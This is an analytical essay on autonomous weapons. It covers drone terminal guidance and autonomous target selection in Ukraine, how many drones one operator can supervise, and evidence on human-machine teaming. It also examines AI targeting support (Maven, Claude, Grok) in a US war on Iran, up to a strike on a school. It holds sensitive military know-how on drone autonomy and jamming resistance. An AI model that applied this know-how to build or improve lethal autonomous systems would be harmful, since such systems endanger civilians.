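The portable jammers cut the link when the pilot needs it most. A drone flying at 80 km/h crosses 300 metres in about 14 seconds, and the pilot has to hit the target in that time. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, during which a lorry driving at 50 km/h moves roughly 30 to 40 metres.

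Terminal guidance avoids all of these problems. Once the pilot has selected a target, software tracks that part of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. The pilot can hand over control while the drone is still outside the jammed area, since the systems in Bondar's study could lock on from about a kilometre away. At 80 km/h, the drone then flies itself for about 45 seconds. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections.

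Most of this software does very little to identify what it is following. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the version on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone with foam and plywood wings. Once the operator designates a target, the software tracks a moving object that stands out from its background. It doesn't classify the object, so the operator alone must tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle.

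Bondar notes that a fibre-optic cable, the alternative to terminal guidance, adds weight, so the drone carries less explosive and can't fly as far. An army that wants both range and resistance to jamming therefore has a strong reason to choose terminal guidance software.

### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

Operators told CSIS for the 2025 study that most small FPV missions succeeded only 10–15 percent of the time, though highly skilled pilots managed 30–50 percent. The study concludes that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that a target that once took eight or nine drones now took one or two. These figures are consistent, since an army should expect to use about eight drones per hit at a 12 percent success rate and 1.3 at 75 percent.

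These figures come from interviews, not trials. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of the companies make the software. Success means hitting within a "reasonable radius", so a drone can succeed without destroying the tank it hits.

The comparison may also overstate how much the software helps. If the higher figure counts only drones that got close enough to lock on, while the lower one counts every drone launched, part of the gap is not due to guidance. Highly skilled pilots also gain less from the software, which about doubles their success rate but raises an average pilot's about fivefold.

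Even so, the case for terminal guidance doesn't depend on the exact success rate. A rate of 50 percent would cut the drones needed for each hit from about eight to two. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module cost $50 to $100, which is cheap if it saves several drones.

### How many drones still have a pilot

No reliable count seems to exist of how many drones people were still flying at the end of 2026. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Use has spread since then. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a January summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes front-line units increasingly using drones that complete the final stage of an attack by themselves. Bondar found that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone had basic AI functions as standard. Russia reportedly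 launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

There is better evidence on how many drones choose their own targets. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reported in August that the two armies had so far used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen. A month later, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thinks it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them could be operating within a few years. So people were probably still choosing the targets for nearly all the drones in use in late 2026, even when software flew the last stretch.

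Pilots and software divide the work differently on different types of drone. An FPV pilot flies the drone towards its target and may leave the final approach to software. On Ukraine's long-range drones, the roles are almost reversed. According to the 2025 CSIS study, their computers can follow a planned route of more than 1,000 points, partly by comparing the ground below with stored images. But on the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind most successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, the final approach was still mainly manual. Before each mission, an operator received a plan of 15 to 20 pages written by other people.

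A person can also choose a drone's target and program the coordinates before launch, so that the drone flies there without a pilot. The share of drones without a pilot would therefore be a poor measure of how many decisions people had given up.

### Too few soldiers

In February 2026, commanders told reporters that front-line units often had only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised soldiers, and sometimes as few as 30 percent. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front, or one person for every 400 to 800 metres. The average front-line soldier was in his mid-forties, about 200,000 troops were absent without leave, and analysts put the overall shortfall at 300,000.

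Ukraine has filled much of the gap with drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister for six months in 2026, said in an interview after his dismissal that drones cause about 95 percent of the casualties Ukraine inflicts on Russian soldiers along the front (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Schmidt (2025) gave a figure of 80 percent a year earlier. Neither man is neutral, since Fedorov moved money from shells to drones while in office and Schmidt invests in companies that supply drones. The two figures may also measure slightly different things. But by both estimates drones cause most of the casualties, and people were flying nearly all of those drones.

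Ground robots have followed the same pattern. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. The vehicles cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those that survived returned to the Ukrainian side. People controlled all of them remotely, which kept soldiers out of danger but still in the loop.

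Using dozens of piloted machines did little to ease the shortage of personnel, because they need many pilots. Those pilots aren't safe behind the lines either, and have become prime targets (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Software helps by making the job easier to learn. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. To further reduce the number of people needed, each operator has to run several machines.

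### How many drones one person can run

The number of drones one person can run depends on how long each needs attention and how long it can then manage alone:

drones per person = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1

Suppose each drone needs 20 seconds of attention and can then fly by itself for 100 seconds. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can attend to five others for 20 seconds each, so one person can run six drones.

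*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian drone unit Lasar's Group has put one pilot in charge of a five-bomber raid to save manpower. The table shows how long each drone would have to operate on its own at that ratio and at 110 drones per person, the ratio in the DARPA finding that Lacey cites.

| Drones per person | Unattended time if each needs 20 seconds | Unattended time if each needs 2 minutes |
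|---|---|---|
| 5 (Lasar's Group) | 80 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 6 | 100 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 110 (DARPA) | About 36 minutes | About 3 hours 40 minutes |

Five bombers per pilot looks quite achievable. A bomber that follows a stored route to its target can fly for several minutes without the pilot's attention, and the pilot can space out the arrivals so that only one drone needs a decision at a time.

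It is much harder for one person to control 110 drones if they have to deal with each one separately. If the operator spent 20 seconds on each drone, it would have to manage alone for 36 minutes before its next turn. That is longer than a typical FPV drone can stay in the air, so most of the drones would finish their flights without the operator looking at them. If the operator instead gave tasks to ten groups of 11 drones and spent 20 seconds on each group, the groups would have to manage alone for only three minutes. But the operator would then know what a group was doing without knowing what any one drone was about to hit.

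The formula also overestimates how many drones one operator can handle, because it assumes that the drones need help one at a time and that switching between them takes no time. If an operator needs ten seconds to work out what each drone is looking at, 20 seconds of attention becomes 30, and the operator can handle only four drones instead of six. Drones in an attack also tend to need decisions at about the same moment. DARPA's finding held 97 percent of the time, but if the other 3 percent came when the swarm reached its targets, the operator would be overloaded when human judgement mattered most.

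Terminal guidance alone barely changes the number of drones each person can fly. If a pilot flies for ten minutes and software takes over for the last 45 seconds, the formula gives 1.08 drones per person. Terminal guidance saves labour mainly by wasting fewer flights. At the hit rates CSIS reported, a pilot without it would need about eight flights, or 80 minutes of flying, to get one hit, while a pilot with it would need about 13 minutes. To run several drones at once, a pilot needs software that can also fly them to the target area.

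Jamming takes the pilot out of the loop for less than a minute at the end of a flight, while the shortage of soldiers moves the pilot from flying one drone to supervising several, with less time to look at each. A drone that needed no link and no operator would solve both problems, and both armies have been testing drones like that.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is the Molniya drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had chosen a petrol station, and software was supposed to pick the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May. Local air defence officials told Kramer that the tests had also targeted military recruitment centres.

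The evidence for autonomy consists of several findings, of varying strength, from this wreck and others in the city. Investigators found cameras but no antennas. Meduza reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. That makes a remote pilot very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the drone chose anything, because a drone flying to stored coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either.

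The drones also carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its American maker, Nvidia, confirmed the model from photographs. Bondar told Kramer that the computer was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But Nvidia sells the same computer to students and start-ups, and a drone could use one just to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The investigators found such pictures on the computer.

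The code is better evidence than the computer because it is the only finding that bears directly on the choice of target. Ukrainian officials say that the module was not encrypted and that its code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, but this account comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, but the article does not show the wreck of the one that killed the three people. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Russia was testing drones that select their own targets. It is likely, but less certain, that the drone that killed the three people was selecting one when it crashed.

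The ordinary Molniya's software follows moving objects that an operator has picked out, so it couldn't have targeted a stationary propane tank. Russia must have put new software on a cheap drone that it already launches by the thousand. The need for an Nvidia computer module probably wouldn't stop Russia from making more. Nvidia doesn't sell the module in Russia but says it is widely available through resellers, and Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile in August, as The Insider reports.

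"Chose" may be too strong a word for what the software did. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". People had decided the place and the type of object, and left the software to find an object of that type. This still gave the software real control, since nobody could check whether someone was standing beside the tank.

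A different Russian drone, the V2U, may have reached full autonomy earlier. Bondar's April 2026 report concludes that Russia had "likely fielded" it as a fully autonomous weapon. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile networks, but those from October and November had no means of communication. Ukrainian analysts also report that V2Us select their own targets and fly in groups, recognising one another by painted markings. The missing modems are physical evidence that no operator was involved. Target selection is harder to establish from a wreck or from watching a drone fly, so "likely" seems right.

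Bondar wrote in her report that the V2U had caused civilian casualties, yet in August she described Zaporizhzhia as the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian drone. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries or if nobody had documented any earlier deaths.

### "Terminator mode" and other Ukrainian tests

Ukraine's nearest case is older, and the evidence for it is much weaker. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the ten-drone trial his company had held two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats the magazine's headline, which treats the deaths as established. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) more carefully discusses what it would mean "if confirmed", and places the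 trial near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024.

The quadcopters flew to a set area in what Kokhanovskyy calls "Terminator mode". "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The drones sent back no video. According to Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test*, later reconnaissance found "a couple" of dead soldiers and a truck.

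There was no video, so nobody saw the drones choose or hit anything. Fighting in Chasiv Yar was heavy at the time, and many other weapons could have killed a soldier found dead there. Even if the drones caused all the losses, ten drones hit at most three targets, which would be a worse rate than CSIS reported for terminal guidance with a human choosing the target. One small trial can't show which works better, but the company has not repeated it, which may suggest it wasn't a great success.

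If the account is true, humans had less control in the trial than in the attack in Zaporizhzhia. The Russian operators picked one petrol station and one kind of object, while Kokhanovskyy's team picked an area and accepted whatever targets the drones found there, which could have included a civilian, a medic or a soldier trying to surrender.

Other Ukrainian reports are harder to classify. Fedorov says Ukraine has struck occupied Crimea with a drone that has no radio link and chooses its own targets, but that nobody is mass-producing it yet. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) describes three drones that decided for themselves when and how to attack, which is different from deciding what to attack. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо. Куди йде автономність дронів* (2026), soldiers of the Khartiia brigade say their Bumblebees, the type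 Lipa flew at Borysivka, can work with or without a pilot. The software helps match a target against a stored database and then follows it until impact. "Without a pilot" might mean that the drone searches for a target alone, or only that it can finish an attack alone.

Manufacturers' claims need particular care because companies have an obvious reason to overstate their products' autonomy. Kokhanovskyy's story could also lead to legal trouble, however, which gives it some credibility. The Russian company ZALA Aero said that one of its Lancet drones had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, an attack that its upgraded software was supposed to make possible. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told Bondar that the drone moved as if a person were flying it. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone has used them in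 combat.

### What people have handed over, and why

People in Ukraine have handed over to machines much of the "engage" step of the kill chain, some of the tracking and, on long-range drones, most of the navigation. They still choose nearly all the targets, decide when to launch and judge the results. The change that matters most for the law of war is people choosing an area or a type of object instead of a specific target. So far, this has happened only in tests and on a small number of Russian drones.

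The "find" step is starting to change as well. One of the Ukrainian systems in the 2025 CSIS study could detect infantry, cars and armoured vehicles and lock onto them from a kilometre away. A pilot who relies on such software may be approving a marked shape that he can barely make out. He is still in the loop but knows less about the target than a pilot who found it himself.

Lacey's reason for removing people is that they decide too slowly. In Ukraine this has rarely been the main reason. If an FPV drone flies for ten minutes and its pilot takes 20 seconds to choose a target, the choice adds about 3 percent to the length of the attack. Speed does matter against moving vehicles, where CSIS says the signal delay alone may make terminal guidance necessary. But that delay comes from the radio equipment, so faster decisions by the pilot would not shorten it.

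Air defence is the most likely exception. The Fourth Law plans sentry drones that would launch by themselves when an enemy FPV drone approached a trench, because the soldiers might have only seconds to react. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, and Small Wars Journal reports that it needs a person only for the last step. If one person spent 20 seconds approving each interception, approving all 64 would take about 21 minutes, and a raid could easily be over by then. Kokhanovskyy would have to let people approve interceptions in groups, bring in more people or automate the last step. Armies already accept supervised autonomy for shooting down missiles, so automating that step would be a smaller change than letting drones hunt for people.

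According to Bondar's 2025 study, Ukraine had not yet used full autonomy on the battlefield mainly because the technology was not ready. Software had trouble with bad weather, camouflage and fast targets. AGI might solve these problems, and the shortage of soldiers would then be a strong reason to let drones choose more of their own targets.

But an AGI would have to fit on the drone to steer it through jamming. A jammed drone can use only the computer it carries, so Ukrainian companies train small models that can run on cheap chips. An AGI in a distant data centre would lose contact with the drone at the same moment as the pilot. It could plan the raid and choose the targets beforehand, but the last 300 metres would still depend on software running on a computer cheap enough to destroy with every hit.

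## Does a human-machine team beat a machine alone?

In Ukraine people still choose nearly all the targets, partly because software can't yet do it well enough. As the software improves, the case for keeping people in the fighting will depend more on whether they improve the result. Most tests find that people do better with AI than without it, but Lacey would leave the people out. To answer him, supporters of human-machine teams need to show that a team beats the machine working alone.

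### How long pairs stayed ahead in chess

Chess is the usual example, because a person working with a computer could once beat a computer playing alone. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A year later Kasparov played the first serious match in which both players could consult a computer. "Freestyle" tournaments followed, in which players could form teams and use any help they liked.

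Two American amateurs using three computers won a freestyle chess tournament in June 2005, beating teams of strong grandmasters. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, ordinary club level, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, had already been eliminated. In a passage reprinted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), Kasparov attributes the win to the amateurs' skill at making their computers look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" beat a strong computer alone.

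Human-machine teams' lead over machines soon narrowed. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that the program Rybka, running alone on 32 processors, had topped the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament in the series. Five of the ten finalists were programs playing alone. A human-machine pair still won the final, though its human member was Vasik Rajlich, who had written Rybka. Many players wanted longer games, mainly to give people a better chance to contribute.

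In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan later compared the quality of moves by freestyle teams, which combine humans and computers, with that of computers playing alone. He used a 2013 program, Stockfish 4, to judge games played between 2005 and 2008. Of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, 85 came from freestyle teams. But when he measured the average size of the errors, the teams did slightly worse than the computers. So even in the teams' best years, their lead depended partly on the measure used.

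By 2017 human-machine pairs had lost their advantage over chess programs playing alone. A program won a $20,000 freestyle tournament that spring, and the best pair came third. In December, after Google DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself chess, *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, declared such pairs obsolete. The tournament is better evidence, because AlphaZero had played other programs, not pairs.

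In centaur chess, where a human teams up with chess programs, the human's job was often to decide which program to trust when two disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the programs became too strong for a human's choice to help, and that another program now makes it.

People may still contribute a little in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. The champion Jon Edwards makes this case in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), recommending a "well-honed human plan". But he says that wins at the top have become very rare, and he blames the Russian team's poor result in one olympiad mainly on sanctions that kept its players from buying powerful computers. His explanation suggests that the hardware now matters more than the player. Still, because so many games are drawn, a person could be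 improving the moves without changing the results.

### What 106 experiments found

Chess is only one game, and it suits computers unusually well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers many more tasks. The researchers searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, so the researchers could compare the team with whichever of the two did better alone.

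They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. A positive figure means the team did better.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, when the task was to decide between options | −0.27 |
| The same, when the task was to create something | +0.19 |
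| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did a good deal better with AI than without it, but on average the teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The teams' advantage on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on 34 results, but they did better on creative tasks than on decisions, and that difference was statistically significant. These findings are more encouraging for officers drafting a plan with software than for an officer approving targets from a list.

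Whether a team beats the machine alone may depend on how good the person is at the task. In an experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. In the same experiment with pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. A person made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, and they suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the software.

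Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference on average. This weakens the case that explanations would let officers supervise a planning system, except where officers can check the explanations themselves, as in the ford example.

The experiments used doctors, students and paid online workers, mostly with weaker AI than armies can now buy, and the results varied widely. Better AI would probably make the average result worse for teams, because teams did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI already outperformed the humans. The researchers think teams might do better if the AI did only the parts it does best. Only three of the experiments fixed such a division of labour in advance, and they showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

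Teams have done better in more recent medical research. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a 2025 study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models did better than either people or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistake. If three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right almost 90 percent of the time, but it does no better than one judge if all three make the same mistakes. Nobody in the 2025 study had a veto, unlike in most of the earlier experiments. A headquarters could combine opinions this way to estimate what the enemy will do, but an officer with 30 seconds to approve a strike wouldn't have time to.

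### When it pays to overrule the machine

A person can improve on a machine by knowing something it doesn't, or by making different mistakes. In either case the person also has to recognise when to overrule it. Suppose the machine makes yes-or-no decisions and is right a share *a* of the time. A reviewer overrules a share *h* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. The team is then right this often:

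*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

The team does better than the machine alone only if *h*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, because there are nine times as many right answers. The table gives the number of correct decisions out of 1,000.

| Reviewer | 90 percent machine | 97 percent machine |
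|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 900 | 970 |
| Overrules 10 percent of answers at random | 820 | 876 |
| Overrules 60 percent of wrong answers and 2 percent of right ones | 942 | 969 |

The random reviewer corrects 10 of the 90 percent machine's errors but spoils 90 of its correct answers, while the skilled reviewer corrects 60 and spoils 18. With the same skill, the second reviewer makes the 97 percent machine very slightly worse. Something similar probably happened to chess players as their programs improved.

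Real decisions often have more than two options, which makes the test harder to pass, because a reviewer who rejects a bad plan may replace it with another bad one. But the formula treats all errors as equally serious. If the 18 errors the reviewer catches in the 97 percent machine are strikes on civilians, and the 19 good answers the reviewer spoils are missed chances to hit a lorry, most people would keep the reviewer. So the legal case for human approval can hold even where approval lowers the overall score.

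The machine's accuracy will also vary from one situation to another. A system that is right 97 percent of the time in general might be right only 60 percent of the time against an enemy using a new decoy. In that case, a reviewer needs to be only one and a half times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to improve the results. An officer would therefore do best to accept the software's answer most of the time and overrule it when she has a fact that it lacks. The captain at the river crossing who has seen the bridge support cracking has such a fact, but an officer who merely dislikes the look of the plan probably doesn't.

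### The Air Force's planning experiments

The military tests closest to this question are the US Air Force's DASH experiments, in which software companies had two weeks to build planning tools and try them with serving battle managers. The first, in 2025, tested a tool for identifying things that might need action (Jane Edwards, *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*, 2025). The Air Force said the tool made the work seven times faster without increasing mistakes. The next two experiments produced more detailed figures.

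| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | Plan responses to problems in the air, at sea, in space and in cyberspace |
| People | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes to produce plans |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Plans in under a minute |
| Workable plans, people | No figure | 48 percent |
| Workable plans, software | 70 percent for one tool | 97 percent for the best tool |

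In DASH 2 the software was about 400 times faster per plan, but Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that not all its plans would work and that the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan to use infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance" and said that changing one algorithm would have raised one tool's accuracy from 70 percent to above 90 percent.

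These accounts can both be right if the people's plans often failed too, and DASH 3 suggests that they may have. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the human plans in that experiment were workable.

The gap between 97 and 48 percent is still misleading, because it compares the best of several tools with people in general. The people were also working outside their training. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately put them under stress. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and often forgot or misremembered it. The software had the same material, but the company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and written passage so that its program could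 read them. A headquarters in a war would have to do that work itself while reports kept arriving.

Weather was also a smaller part of DASH 3 than it would be in a real operation. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so the organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields. At least one tool had handled weather badly in DASH 2, and the 97 percent figure may not show that the developers had fixed the problem.

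The software's speed still matters. If 70 percent of its plans work, ten plans contain about seven good ones, more than people wrote in 16 minutes. An officer who took a minute to check each plan would still finish sooner than the human planners. She might also be good at checking, since someone who couldn't write a plan in time may still know that a certain missile won't work through cloud. But two companies in DASH 2 each produced over 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At a minute each, checking the solutions to one problem would take about five hours. In practice, more software would have to narrow the list first.

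The published results don't show whether a team beat the software alone. DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the tools, so it can only show whether the software helps people. DASH 3's figures compare people with machines. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That fits the finding that teams do better at creating than at deciding, but the Air Force would have to score the plans before and after she worked on them to know whether she improved them.

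The 2026 experiments haven't settled this either. In May the Air Force linked three tools so that one identified possible threats, another matched weapons to them and a third wrote plans. A captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), but the data analysis was still under way. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes a later experiment in which the rules of engagement changed partway through. Responding to such a change tests human judgement better than matching missiles to targets does, but she gives no figures on the quality of the plans.

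Even a fair score for "workable" plans would come before any enemy had reacted. Convenient measures have misled armies before. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), the Italian officer Vincenzo Gallitelli writes that US units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and that only 2 percent of American commanders in a later survey thought the body count was a good measure of success. The DASH tools also did only one of the Air Force's 13 steps for producing a plan ready to carry out, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for use.

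### Dogfights and uncrewed wingmen

The clearest case of a machine beating a person at a military task comes from simulated air combat. In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI pilots flying simulated F-16s with guns only. The winner, built by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. It had perfect information about where his aircraft was, which no real sensor provides. It also had no life to risk when it made head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision.

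DARPA and the Air Force then moved to real aircraft. AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. That September, it fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with the aircraft coming within about 600 metres of each other. DARPA didn't say who won. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

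Neither test compared AI alone with a human-machine team, but both suggest that a person would add little to the manoeuvring. A pilot who disagreed with a turn would have a fraction of a second to notice and correct it, and the software would usually be right. A safety pilot is still useful, because preventing one collision may be worth many unnecessary interruptions.

A loyal wingman drone makes better use of the pilot, who assigns it tasks instead of steering it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this kind of fixed division of labour but found few experiments on it. The pilot might know that an airliner has strayed off its route, or that headquarters has called off the mission. The drone's software could act on either fact, but someone has to supply the information.

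The Atlantic Council counted at least one active uncrewed wingman programme each in Australia, Britain, China, India, Russia, Turkey and the United States by 2023. The two American prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. That December an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile while working with two crewed aircraft. These flights show that pilots and uncrewed jets can work together, but not that the jets would have done worse following orders written before take-off.

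To find out, an air force would have to fly the same missions with the software alone and with a pilot assisting it, and include surprises that only the pilot knew about. The result would depend largely on the number of surprises. On a raid against a fixed radar station, the pilot might have nothing to add after take-off. On a patrol near a busy airliner route, one message from the pilot could matter more than the software's flying skill, unless the enemy had jammed the link.

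## What does human approval catch when software proposes the targets?

What armies call a decision-support system proposes targets or plans, which people accept or reject. An officer who approves targets this way usually has less to add than a pilot who warns a wingman drone about a stray airliner. The pilot gives the drone a fact that its software lacks, while most of what the officer knows about each target comes from the software that proposed it.

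The United States used software that proposes targets on a very large scale in its war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in a strike that commanders had approved.

### How Maven turns data into targets

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is a product of the American software company Palantir. QOSHE's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), an article by the political scientist Craig Albert, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe most of the process:

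1. Satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and human informants supply data. Some of it arrives through Lattice, a system from the company Anduril that links cameras and other sensors.
2. Maven combines the data and identifies possible targets.
3. It ranks them by strategic importance and helps choose the weapons.
4. Officers check the proposals, and commanders decide which ones to strike.

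Albert calls Claude, Anthropic's language model, a "reasoning layer" inside Maven. The New York Times (2026) is a little more specific. It reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. If Claude pointed to the wrong place, the officers could examine it and reject it, but they would find it much harder to notice that a summary had left out a report about a building's new use.

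*Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in the opening strikes, even though President Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) describes a court filing in which the government said that Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, had also helped enable strikes.

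Lacey writes in Small Wars Journal that Maven made targeting five times faster and that Claude added another tenfold increase. Together that would be fiftyfold, but he gives no source. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that intelligence about threats now reaches some American cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. This clearly helps pilots, who can dodge a missile without anyone having to approve a target.

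Public evidence on accuracy is scarcer, and it is old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since then.

### How fast the strikes came

Lacey's figure of more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days is close to the official one, but the official figure counts targets. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the official figure at a briefing, which Lopez (2026) reported for the Pentagon in *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*. One target may take several strikes, so the number of strikes was probably higher.

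US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, published running totals of targets struck. One is in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 6 April, and WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports an early one. Subtracting each total from the next and dividing by the days between them gives an average daily pace, which is approximate because the totals are rounded.

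| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second day | About 250 | 250 |
| Days 3 to 13 | About 4,750 | 430 |
| Days 14 to 29 | About 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | About 2,000 | 220 |

Caine said that the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, Lopez reports in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Hundreds of the targets in the opening attack were on lists before the war. Lacey therefore gives Maven and Claude too much credit by saying they made it possible to plan and carry out the whole campaign. The software probably mattered more for the 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which appeared once aircraft were already in the air.

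### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead.

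The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which the Revolutionary Guards still used and which American forces attacked the same morning. Satellite pictures show that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. They also show that watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, still listed the building as military when it passed its data to CENTCOM, whose officers used it to create the coordinates.

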